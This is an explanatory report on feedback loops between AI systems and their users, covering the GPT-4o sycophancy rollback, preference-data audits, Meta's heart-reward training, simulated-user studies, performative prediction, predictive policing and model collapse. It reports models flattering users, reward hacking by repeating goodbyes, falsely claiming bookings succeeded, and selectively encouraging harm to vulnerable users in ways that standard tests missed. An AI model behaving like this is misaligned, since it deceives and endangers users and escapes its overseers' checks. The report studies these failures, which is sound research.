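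The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

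OpenAI rolled back only one version, to a late-March update known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered GG too sycophantic as well, and wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying in this way. The company kept GG to preserve its improvements in maths, science and coding. Users' complaints therefore acted as a partial balancing loop, which removed the latest increase in flattery but not the one before.

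People in the A/B test liked a version that the public then ridiculed. The loudest critics may not have been typical users. People may also enjoy praise in a single answer but tire of it after several days, which a short test would miss. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, supports the second explanation, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

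#### How well the causes are established

OpenAI's managers and employees agree that users liked HH in tests and that the company overrode its testers' doubts. These are the best-supported parts of the story, but all the witnesses worked at OpenAI, which has published no figures from the A/B test.

The claim that ratings made the model more sycophantic has weaker support. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, more simply, that the engineers had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. To test either explanation, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without the new reward and compare the results. It has not published such a comparison, and nobody outside the company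 can make one.

OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, messages from invented users that called for correction or caution. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The profiles were synthetic rather than real ChatGPT memories, so the result makes it plausible that memory worsened sycophancy in April 2025 but doesn't show that it did.

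### Whether people prefer sycophancy

The loop depends on users approving of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and then a chatbot's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version that took their side or one that did not.

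In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, although it left them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They called it objective or fair about as often as they did the other one. The 2026 version of the study in *Science*, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people, also reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

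However, the comparison chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The result therefore shows that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that condemns them. It doesn't show whether they prefer flattery to a balanced answer, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. People also said they intended to return, but the researchers did not check whether anyone did.

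The experiments in the *Science* study measured only one part of a possible feedback loop between sycophancy and engagement. No participant came back for a second conversation, and no developer trained a model on participants' ratings. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as showing that users' preference for sycophancy creates a feedback loop with engagement.

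Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made a better comparison by randomly assigning 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each person discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with their assigned version. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The baseline had no special instructions.

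| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Effect on users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than all the others, and less trusted than the baseline |
| Baseline | 59.6% | No significant difference from either sycophantic version |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the baseline |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the baseline |

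The accuracy figures come from a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. On a five-point scale, people were 0.64 points less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the baseline. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not measurably improve its ratings, and the number of messages people exchanged with it did not differ significantly between versions.

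This pattern suggests that selection for approval would push a blunt chatbot towards the usual level of agreement and then have little further effect. But the usual level is already high, since the baseline agreed with users' stated views in 72 to 80 percent of cases on three published tests. The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a point. A company running an A/B test on hundreds of thousands of people can detect differences that small and act on them. That may be how HH stood out even though its predecessor already flattered people.

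Naveed and Fain also can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of tone. If people disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement, a developer could improve its ratings by making it kinder without making it less honest, but there is no easy remedy if they disliked being disagreed with at all.

#### Users who notice

Some people recognise flattery and resist it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Users there tested the chatbot by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, asking the same question from opposite points of view, or giving the same text to a competing model. Some gave the chatbot a persona or strict instructions to make it more critical. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing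 with trauma, looked for affirmation and found it helpful.

The researchers searched for posts about flattery on one forum, so the study can't show how common either group is. But having both groups among users could affect the loop. People who dislike flattery may suppress it with their own instructions or move to a competitor, and people who want it may stay and rate it highly. The developer would then get a growing share of its ratings from people who like flattery, even if nobody's tastes changed. Pagan and colleagues would class the departures as a sampling loop.

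### What preference data rewards

Developers train models on comparisons of answers, which offer another test of whether people prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked three public collections of these comparisons. They used a language model to score how far each answer validated the user's claims, then compared the scores of the chosen and rejected answers.

| Collection | Chosen answer more validating | Equal | Chosen answer less validating |
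|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers on a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for validation is weak. Excluding ties, people chose the more validating answer about 59 percent of the time in the first two collections and 52 percent in the third. Much of this preference is also harmless, because a user who is right deserves agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter people because people prefer flattery.

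When users made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, raters favored the more validating answer by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they favored the less validating answer by 2 points. The Chatbot Arena result gives some reason for concern about training on ordinary users' ratings, because that collection most resembles the ratings people give in a chatbot app. Its voters ask their own questions and choose the answer they personally like. Who gives the ratings and what the developer asks them to judge may therefore matter more than any general human fondness for praise.

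A weak preference in the data can also become a strong one in the model, as Glickman and Sharot found with noisy human answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the comparisons they audited, so they could not test whether this happens with validation.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on scores from an AI judge, which some developers use in place of human raters. The judge scored answers according to a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small model with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group's rate of inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points above the second's. The gap grew to 1.7 points after 500 steps and 3.0 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have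 this effect; among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Replacing users with an AI judge therefore does not reliably remove the pressure to agree, because the judge's criteria may indirectly reward agreement.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

The most detailed public account of training on real users' reactions comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a model to predict which messages would get one, using a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and released each version to a random group of users.

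| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. The largest increases in hearts came in role play, relationship support and companionship. The trained versions also kept saying goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

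Helpfulness, as measured by the team's own scoring model, fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one, and safety scores fell too. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and gave lower scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues recommend the moderate version as a good compromise. Its 9.7 percent increase is barely statistically significant, and their calculation treats every message as independent. Messages from the same person probably resemble each other, so the true margin of error is wider and the increase could be due to chance. The 28 percent increase is much less likely to be due to chance.

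The choice of measure affected how the model changed. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and steered conversations toward an end, but HH, which did well on return visits, steered them toward continuing. Still, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of first-day messages were more likely to be active in their second week, even after the team adjusted for how much they had used the chatbot that day. But an enthusiastic person may give more hearts and come back more often without either causing the other.

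Han and colleagues also propose using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. Across ten past versions that Meta had not trained for hearts, the prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. But if a company uses the same score for training and for approving releases, the release check can't catch a trick that training rewarded, such as saying goodbye too often.

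The experiment covered one round of the loop. For a second round, Meta would collect hearts given to the new chatbot and train again. If "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, the new data would contain even more goodbyes for the model to copy. If people had tired of them, the loop would weaken. We can't tell from the published results which would happen.

### Repeated training on simulated users

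Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did run the training loop repeatedly, but with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model, which then gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The team trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. They tested four settings:

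| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encouraged the behaviour |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claimed success, or talked the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Having taken the action and enjoyed it | Left out the risks and nudged the user towards it |
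| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Results were similar with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users vulnerable. Even when just 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Training would eliminate harmful encouragement if the chatbot treated all users alike, because 98 percent would dislike it, but a chatbot that can tell users apart can please both groups. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, so training on their judgments offers less opportunity for this kind of targeting.

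Targeting also hides the problem from tests that report averages. After training with simulated users, 2 percent of whom were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, by OpenAI's count. Two percent of them would be 10 million people, though the 2 percent is a setting in the simulation, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable.

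#### Filters that backfired

The team tried to prevent the harm in two ways. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, it did little to stop the harmful behaviour. It also improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect.

They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter did not flag this as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed the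 filter.

#### Whether the simulated users are realistic

Simulated users gave all the ratings for these chatbots. Williams and colleagues concede that this feedback is not representative of real users in every setting, and they call the setup for risky actions unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful answers. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human evaluations could make a model better at convincing people of wrong answers.

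It is also uncertain whether real ratings would provide enough examples to learn from. Meta's training data contained 100,000 messages with hearts. If 2 percent came from vulnerable people, the chatbot would have 2,000 examples to connect with signs of vulnerability in very different conversations. The simulated vulnerable users were much more alike, since the team generated them from a description of someone gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the chatbot was not explicitly told that a user was gullible, but the pattern may still have been easier to find than in real data.

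The simulated users' rules for giving ratings also stayed fixed, so the experiment shows only how a model adapts to people. Real users might change too. They might grow suspicious after a missed flight, or come to depend on the chatbot and rate it more generously.

### Faster loops

A company can react to users much faster than in the case of the GPT-4o update, which took weeks to prepare. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai Research, which runs an app for social chatbots. The company's software automatically derived labels from users' behaviour and trained a model to score how engaging a reply would be. The chatbot then generated several replies, and the software rejected those with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70 percent longer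 and raised retention by more than 30 percent, though neither figure shows whether the users were better off.

With this design, a company can change what users see by updating only the scoring model, which can make each cycle of the feedback loop faster and less expensive. The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was small even then, so the method did not need an especially capable chatbot to affect how long people stayed.

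Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has trained models on whether programmers accept their suggestions. Acceptance is probably a better sign of usefulness than a heart, because bad code often fails when someone runs it. The penalty for a rejected suggestion affects how often the model should make one. Suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and making no suggestion earns 0. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance then earns 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, on average. This is positive only if p is above 25 percent, so the model does best by making no suggestion when p is lower. Without the penalty, it would do best by always making a suggestion. Even with the penalty, a programmer may accept code that looks right but contains a mistake that appears months later, after the model has received its reward.

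### Chasing engagement without retraining

A model can also adapt to users' reactions without being retrained. Suppose a company uses a language model to write social media posts. It gives the model a list of its earlier posts, with the number of replies each received, and tells it to get more replies. If the angriest post drew the most replies, the model can infer this from the list and write an angrier one. That post is added to the list with its own reply count, and the process repeats. In 2024, Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking, because the model pursues a higher count using only the text it is given.

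The loop can complete a round within hours, without a training team or a release decision. A pre-release test would miss it if the model received single requests without past reactions. The company could stop the model's drift by deleting the record of past reactions, because the model's parameters have not changed. But readers who had come to expect angrier posts might still respond to them more than before.

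## Retraining on data the system has already shaped

A system can influence its own training data even if nobody rewards it for approval or engagement. A navigation app may predict that a side road will be clear, and drivers who trust the prediction then fill the road. The developer, who wants only accurate predictions, retrains the app on its traffic records, which now depend partly on what the app predicted.

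### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it is about. They ask what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that people produced in response to the previous version. Each time, training looks for the parameters that minimise the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The result depends on three quantities:

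- *Sensitivity* (ε) is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The size of a shift is the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- *Smoothness* (β) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit.
- *Strong convexity* (γ) is the least curvature the loss can have. If the loss curves steeply around its minimum, a shift in the data moves the minimum only a little. If the loss is nearly flat there, the same shift can move it a long way.

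Suppose two versions of a model differ by some distance, and the developer retrains each on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

distance after retraining ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance before

If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining therefore converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts. For example, if ε = 0.3, β = 4 and γ = 2, the ratio is 0.6. The model's distance from the stable one is then at most 8 percent of its original value after five rounds, and at most 0.6 percent after ten.

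If ε is 0.6 instead, εβ/γ is 1.2 and convergence is no longer guaranteed. The distance could grow to 6.2 times its original size in ten rounds, but εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain, and the true gain may be much lower. Perdomo and colleagues saw convergence without the guarantee in a simulation based on a real credit-scoring data set, in which loan applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to get better scores. One retraining method, which moved the model by a single small step each round, has a stricter condition for guaranteed convergence. None of the sensitivities they tested met that condition, but the method still converged at the lower ones.

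For any β and γ, there are problems with a value of 1 or more in which retraining never converges. The predictions can oscillate instead of running away. Suppose everyone avoids a road when the app predicts a jam and takes it when the app predicts none. Retraining then alternates between the two predictions for ever, and both are always wrong. This is a balancing loop that overcorrects. The theorem covers it because sensitivity measures how far the data move, regardless of direction.

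The theorem does not cover chatbots, because large neural networks don't have strongly convex losses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any assumption fails. The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. This rules out hysteresis, such as the lasting changes to follow lists on X.

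### Why a stable model may not be a good one

A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data it produces. It may still do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a borrower has a 10 percent chance of default on an ordinary loan. The lender charges more for higher predicted risk, and the extra interest adds half of the predicted probability to the true one. A prediction of 10 percent then leads to a default rate of 15 percent. After retraining, the model predicts 15 percent and the default rate rises to 17.5 percent. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 20 percent. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, although the extra interest causes half of the defaults.

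A stable model may not have the lowest possible loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads 70 percent of the time if the model predicted a 50 percent chance, and each percentage point above 50 in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the true chance. The stable prediction is 75 percent, which matches the true chance and has an average squared error of 0.188. A prediction of 83 percent is too high, since it raises the true chance only to 77 percent, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A developer who minimised error while accounting for the model's effect on people could likewise end up making them more predictable without making them better off.

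Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the one with the lowest loss when sensitivity is low relative to convexity. This result is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't cover harm to the borrower.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software directs patrols using crime records that include what earlier patrols found. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for crimes recorded in regions A and B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the region that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

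Even if the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either region, the share of red balls settles at a random value, which is one half only by luck. That value depends on the starting balls and the first few draws, so early chance events have a lasting effect, as with the first farmer in Maruyama's city. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

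Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. In the long run, B's share of the patrols approaches 100 percent, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give it only slightly more than half.

This runaway can be extremely slow. If one averages out the luck, the ratio of B's balls to A's grows as the tenth root of the number of A's balls. For the ratio to go from one-to-one to nine-to-one, that number would have to increase by a factor of about 3.5 billion. When regions are this similar, early chance events matter more in any real city than the eventual limit.

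The process speeds up when crime rates differ more or the software forgets old records. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. They compared the region with the most recorded crime with the region that came second, and then with a region picked at random:

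| Share of patrols sent to the top region | Compared with the second | Compared with the random region |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to estimated crime | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Learning only from what patrols find | 100% | 100% |
| Learning equally from patrols and residents' reports | about 60% | about 66% |

The last row comes from Ensign and colleagues' formula for an urn without forgetting. They emphasise that residents' reports do not fully correct the bias, but in this example the remaining error is only three to five percentage points. Residents' reports enter the records wherever the officer is, which keeps the loop from running away. This result assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that they don't.

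The correction changes only the data. If the software sends officers to region A 90 percent of the time and to region B 10 percent, it discards the records of 90 percent of the crimes they find in A and 10 percent of those they find in B. Each region then contributes to the remaining records in proportion to its crime rate, however often officers visit. Alternatively, the software can keep every record but give it less weight the more often officers patrol that region, a standard correction in survey research. Ensign and colleagues tested the first method on PredPol, a commercial program, in one-year simulations. The corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split between regions, while the uncorrected ones fluctuated wildly and did not approach it. The correction can't supply records of crimes in a region that officers never visit, and it may fail if officers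 find a larger share of the crimes in some regions than in others.

This evidence comes from models. Ensign and colleagues built on an earlier study by Lum and Isaac (2016), which also simulated PredPol, using Oakland's police records and an artificial population of drug users. Neither team observed officers following the software. PredPol's developers published randomised field trials in 2015, but a trial of whether the software helps to find or prevent crime would not measure the loop. To measure it, researchers would have to retrain separate copies of the software on records from different patrol patterns and compare their predictions with an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims.

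### Models trained on the output of earlier models

People publish text written by language models on the web, where developers collect data to train later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training on such text can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety over successive generations of models. In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

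One cause is that every sample is finite. Suppose a model mentions a rare disease in one of every 1,000 documents on average, and it generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37 percent. If that happens and each model trains only on its predecessor's output, neither the successor nor any later model can learn about the disease.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the spread of the curve eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically halves in about 70 generations, but with a million samples it takes about 690,000. Sampling error alone would therefore hardly affect a model trained on a huge data set. But the team describes two other sources of error that more data can't remove. A model may be too simple to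 represent the original data, and the training procedure may have its own biases.

They also trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of passages from those articles. They then trained the next generation on the continuations and repeated the process. Later generations were worse at predicting real text and sometimes wrote things that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. But those models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

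### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, responded to an earlier version of this work. They objected that most studies discarded the old data in every generation, whereas real training sets keep growing. They compared the two cases in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation's model produced new data for the next. If the first model's average squared error is 1, the later errors are:

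| Generation | New data replace the old | New data replace the old, in ever larger sets | New data join the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When new data replace the old, each model carries over all of its predecessor's error and adds a fixed amount. The loop gain is exactly 1, so the error grows linearly. When data accumulate, old errors remain but each new one is smaller. The tenth batch, for example, makes up only a tenth of the training set, so its noise moves the model a tenth as far as the first batch's did and adds a hundredth as much squared error. As a multiple of the first batch's squared error, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

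The middle column shows that if each generation trains on a larger set containing only its predecessor's output, the error grows more slowly but still has no limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found similar patterns in neural networks. They trained small language models on children's stories. Performance got worse from one generation to the next when new stories replaced the old ones, but not when the old stories were kept and new ones added. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data came from models. A model of molecular structures also held steady when data accumulated. With pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

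#### Disagreement about what counts as collapse

In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. They disagree about whether a large but limited increase in error counts as collapse.

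Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation paper, argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data. They take the loss of rare cases seriously because it may particularly affect marginalised groups.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing the model with one trained on the same amount of real data. In the linear example, ten batches of real data would reduce the error to about 0.1. With one real batch and nine synthetic ones, the error is 1.55, about 15 times as large. By this standard the model has collapsed, even though its error will never exceed 1.64. Synthetic data may therefore stop a model from improving long before they make it useless.

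Newer theoretical work supports the benefit of accumulating data but shows that it doesn't always prevent collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, in linear regression, collapse is certain when data are replaced and almost surely doesn't occur when they accumulate, whereas the earlier proof covered only the average outcome. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) derives a criterion for whether accumulation prevents collapse in bell curves, even when the share of real data shrinks towards zero. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir (2025) showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

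No fixed share of real data is always safe. Keeping 10 percent of the original articles was nearly enough for OPT-125m, but in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), models trained on 10 percent fresh data in each round drifted progressively further from the true distribution.

Old data can also help in performative prediction. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a wider range of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

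### Chatbot habits in human language

A model can affect later training data through people's writing as well as its own, because people may adopt a chatbot's words and ideas. *Technohybridism* (2026), a conceptual paper, distinguishes this social loop from model collapse. People choose which expressions to keep and pass on, and this can change a community's language even if nobody retrains a model.

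*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) looked for such changes in podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, focusing on words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". The researchers estimated how often speakers would have used "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release. After the release, "delve" rose above this estimate in both collections. In the academic talks, applying the same method to the comparison words gave a p-value of 0.010, so a gap this large would be unusual for an ordinary word. "Comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also became significantly more common.

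Some of the academics may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped write, and its influence on academic writing is well documented. The podcasts are better evidence that people have absorbed the words, because speech there is more spontaneous. Even so, a preference for "delve" does not mean that people have adopted a chatbot's opinions.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that a similar loop could entrench opinions, including false ones. In its mathematical model, many users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each collects private evidence, consults a chatbot and treats its answer as independent information. But the chatbot has learned from the users, so its answer includes their own evidence, which they then count twice.

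Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. With N − 1 users, the loop gain is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the gain is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is more than 1, shared confidence grows exponentially while private evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the gain is 1.21.

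Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but it depends on how the chatbot combines beliefs. In their model, the chatbot adds users' confidence together, as if each user had independent evidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), the gain would equal λ₂ however many users there were. Lock-in would then require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger, and that fact-checking and other outside information work against lock-in.

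They then simulated 100 people with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each simulated person had an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised the whole group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But nobody received new evidence, and the instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority. The convergence may also reflect the tendencies of the language model used for every role.

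#### What changed when new models arrived

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected over a year from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They extracted concepts from the users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics and religion. They treated the dates when the website switched model versions as natural experiments, and tested whether the trend in diversity changed direction or speed on those dates.

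The trend in the main measure turned downwards at all three switches the team could study. Other measures gave less consistent results, especially for the last GPT-3.5 update. Over the whole year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures declined after updates. Only two of these declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

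Qiu and colleagues describe this as the first real-world evidence of a loop between people and language models that reinforces users' beliefs, but the claim goes beyond what the data show. A new version could narrow what people discuss because it refuses more requests or writes in a different style, even if its training included nothing from earlier users. The researchers acknowledge that they aren't certain what caused the drops, and that OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations. They argue that the second point doesn't matter if WildChat resembles ordinary ChatGPT use, but that resemblance can't show what the new versions learned from users.

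### Whether the influence returns to later models

The experiments on model collapse create the feedback loop directly by training each model on its predecessor's output. The studies of speech and of WildChat measure how models may affect people, but neither traces a changed word or opinion into a later model's training to measure how much it changes that model's output.

Words that chatbots overuse could plausibly return to later models, since language models learn from human writing, but the effect may be weak. Suppose that training makes each new chatbot overuse a word by 10 units, and that 30 percent of the excess in one model's output reaches the next through web text and human imitation. The gain is 0.3, and the excess settles at 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14 units. Of these, 10 would come from the way developers train each model and only about 4 from the loop. The same habit could also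 spread between companies. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies how developers may unintentionally train their models on text from other developers' models.

To measure the return link, researchers could choose an expression that one chatbot overuses and train two copies of a new model, one on human text from before the chatbot's release and one on human text from afterwards. If the second copy used the expression more, people would have passed the habit on to the new model. The researchers would have to remove machine-written text from the later sample. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such text in training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains it. Transcripts of unscripted conversations would be a safer source, since people certainly spoke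 the words, but other changes in language over the same period could still affect the comparison.

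## Usage, revenue and investment in larger models

A deployed model can also affect its successors through money, even if the developer never trains on users' data. Developers use revenue and investment to pay for computing power and staff for the next model, which may attract more users. Customers can switch to a new model within days, but a data centre takes a year or more to build, so developers must commit most of the money long before they know what the next model will earn.

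### From a better model to revenue

OpenAI's results in late 2026 suggest that new models can affect revenue within a few months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes that quarter's growth to new models, price cuts and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for the user. Growth then stalled. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts annualised revenue (what the company would earn in a year at its current rate of sales) at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed a weak launch of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, according to Park's Korean summary, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026).

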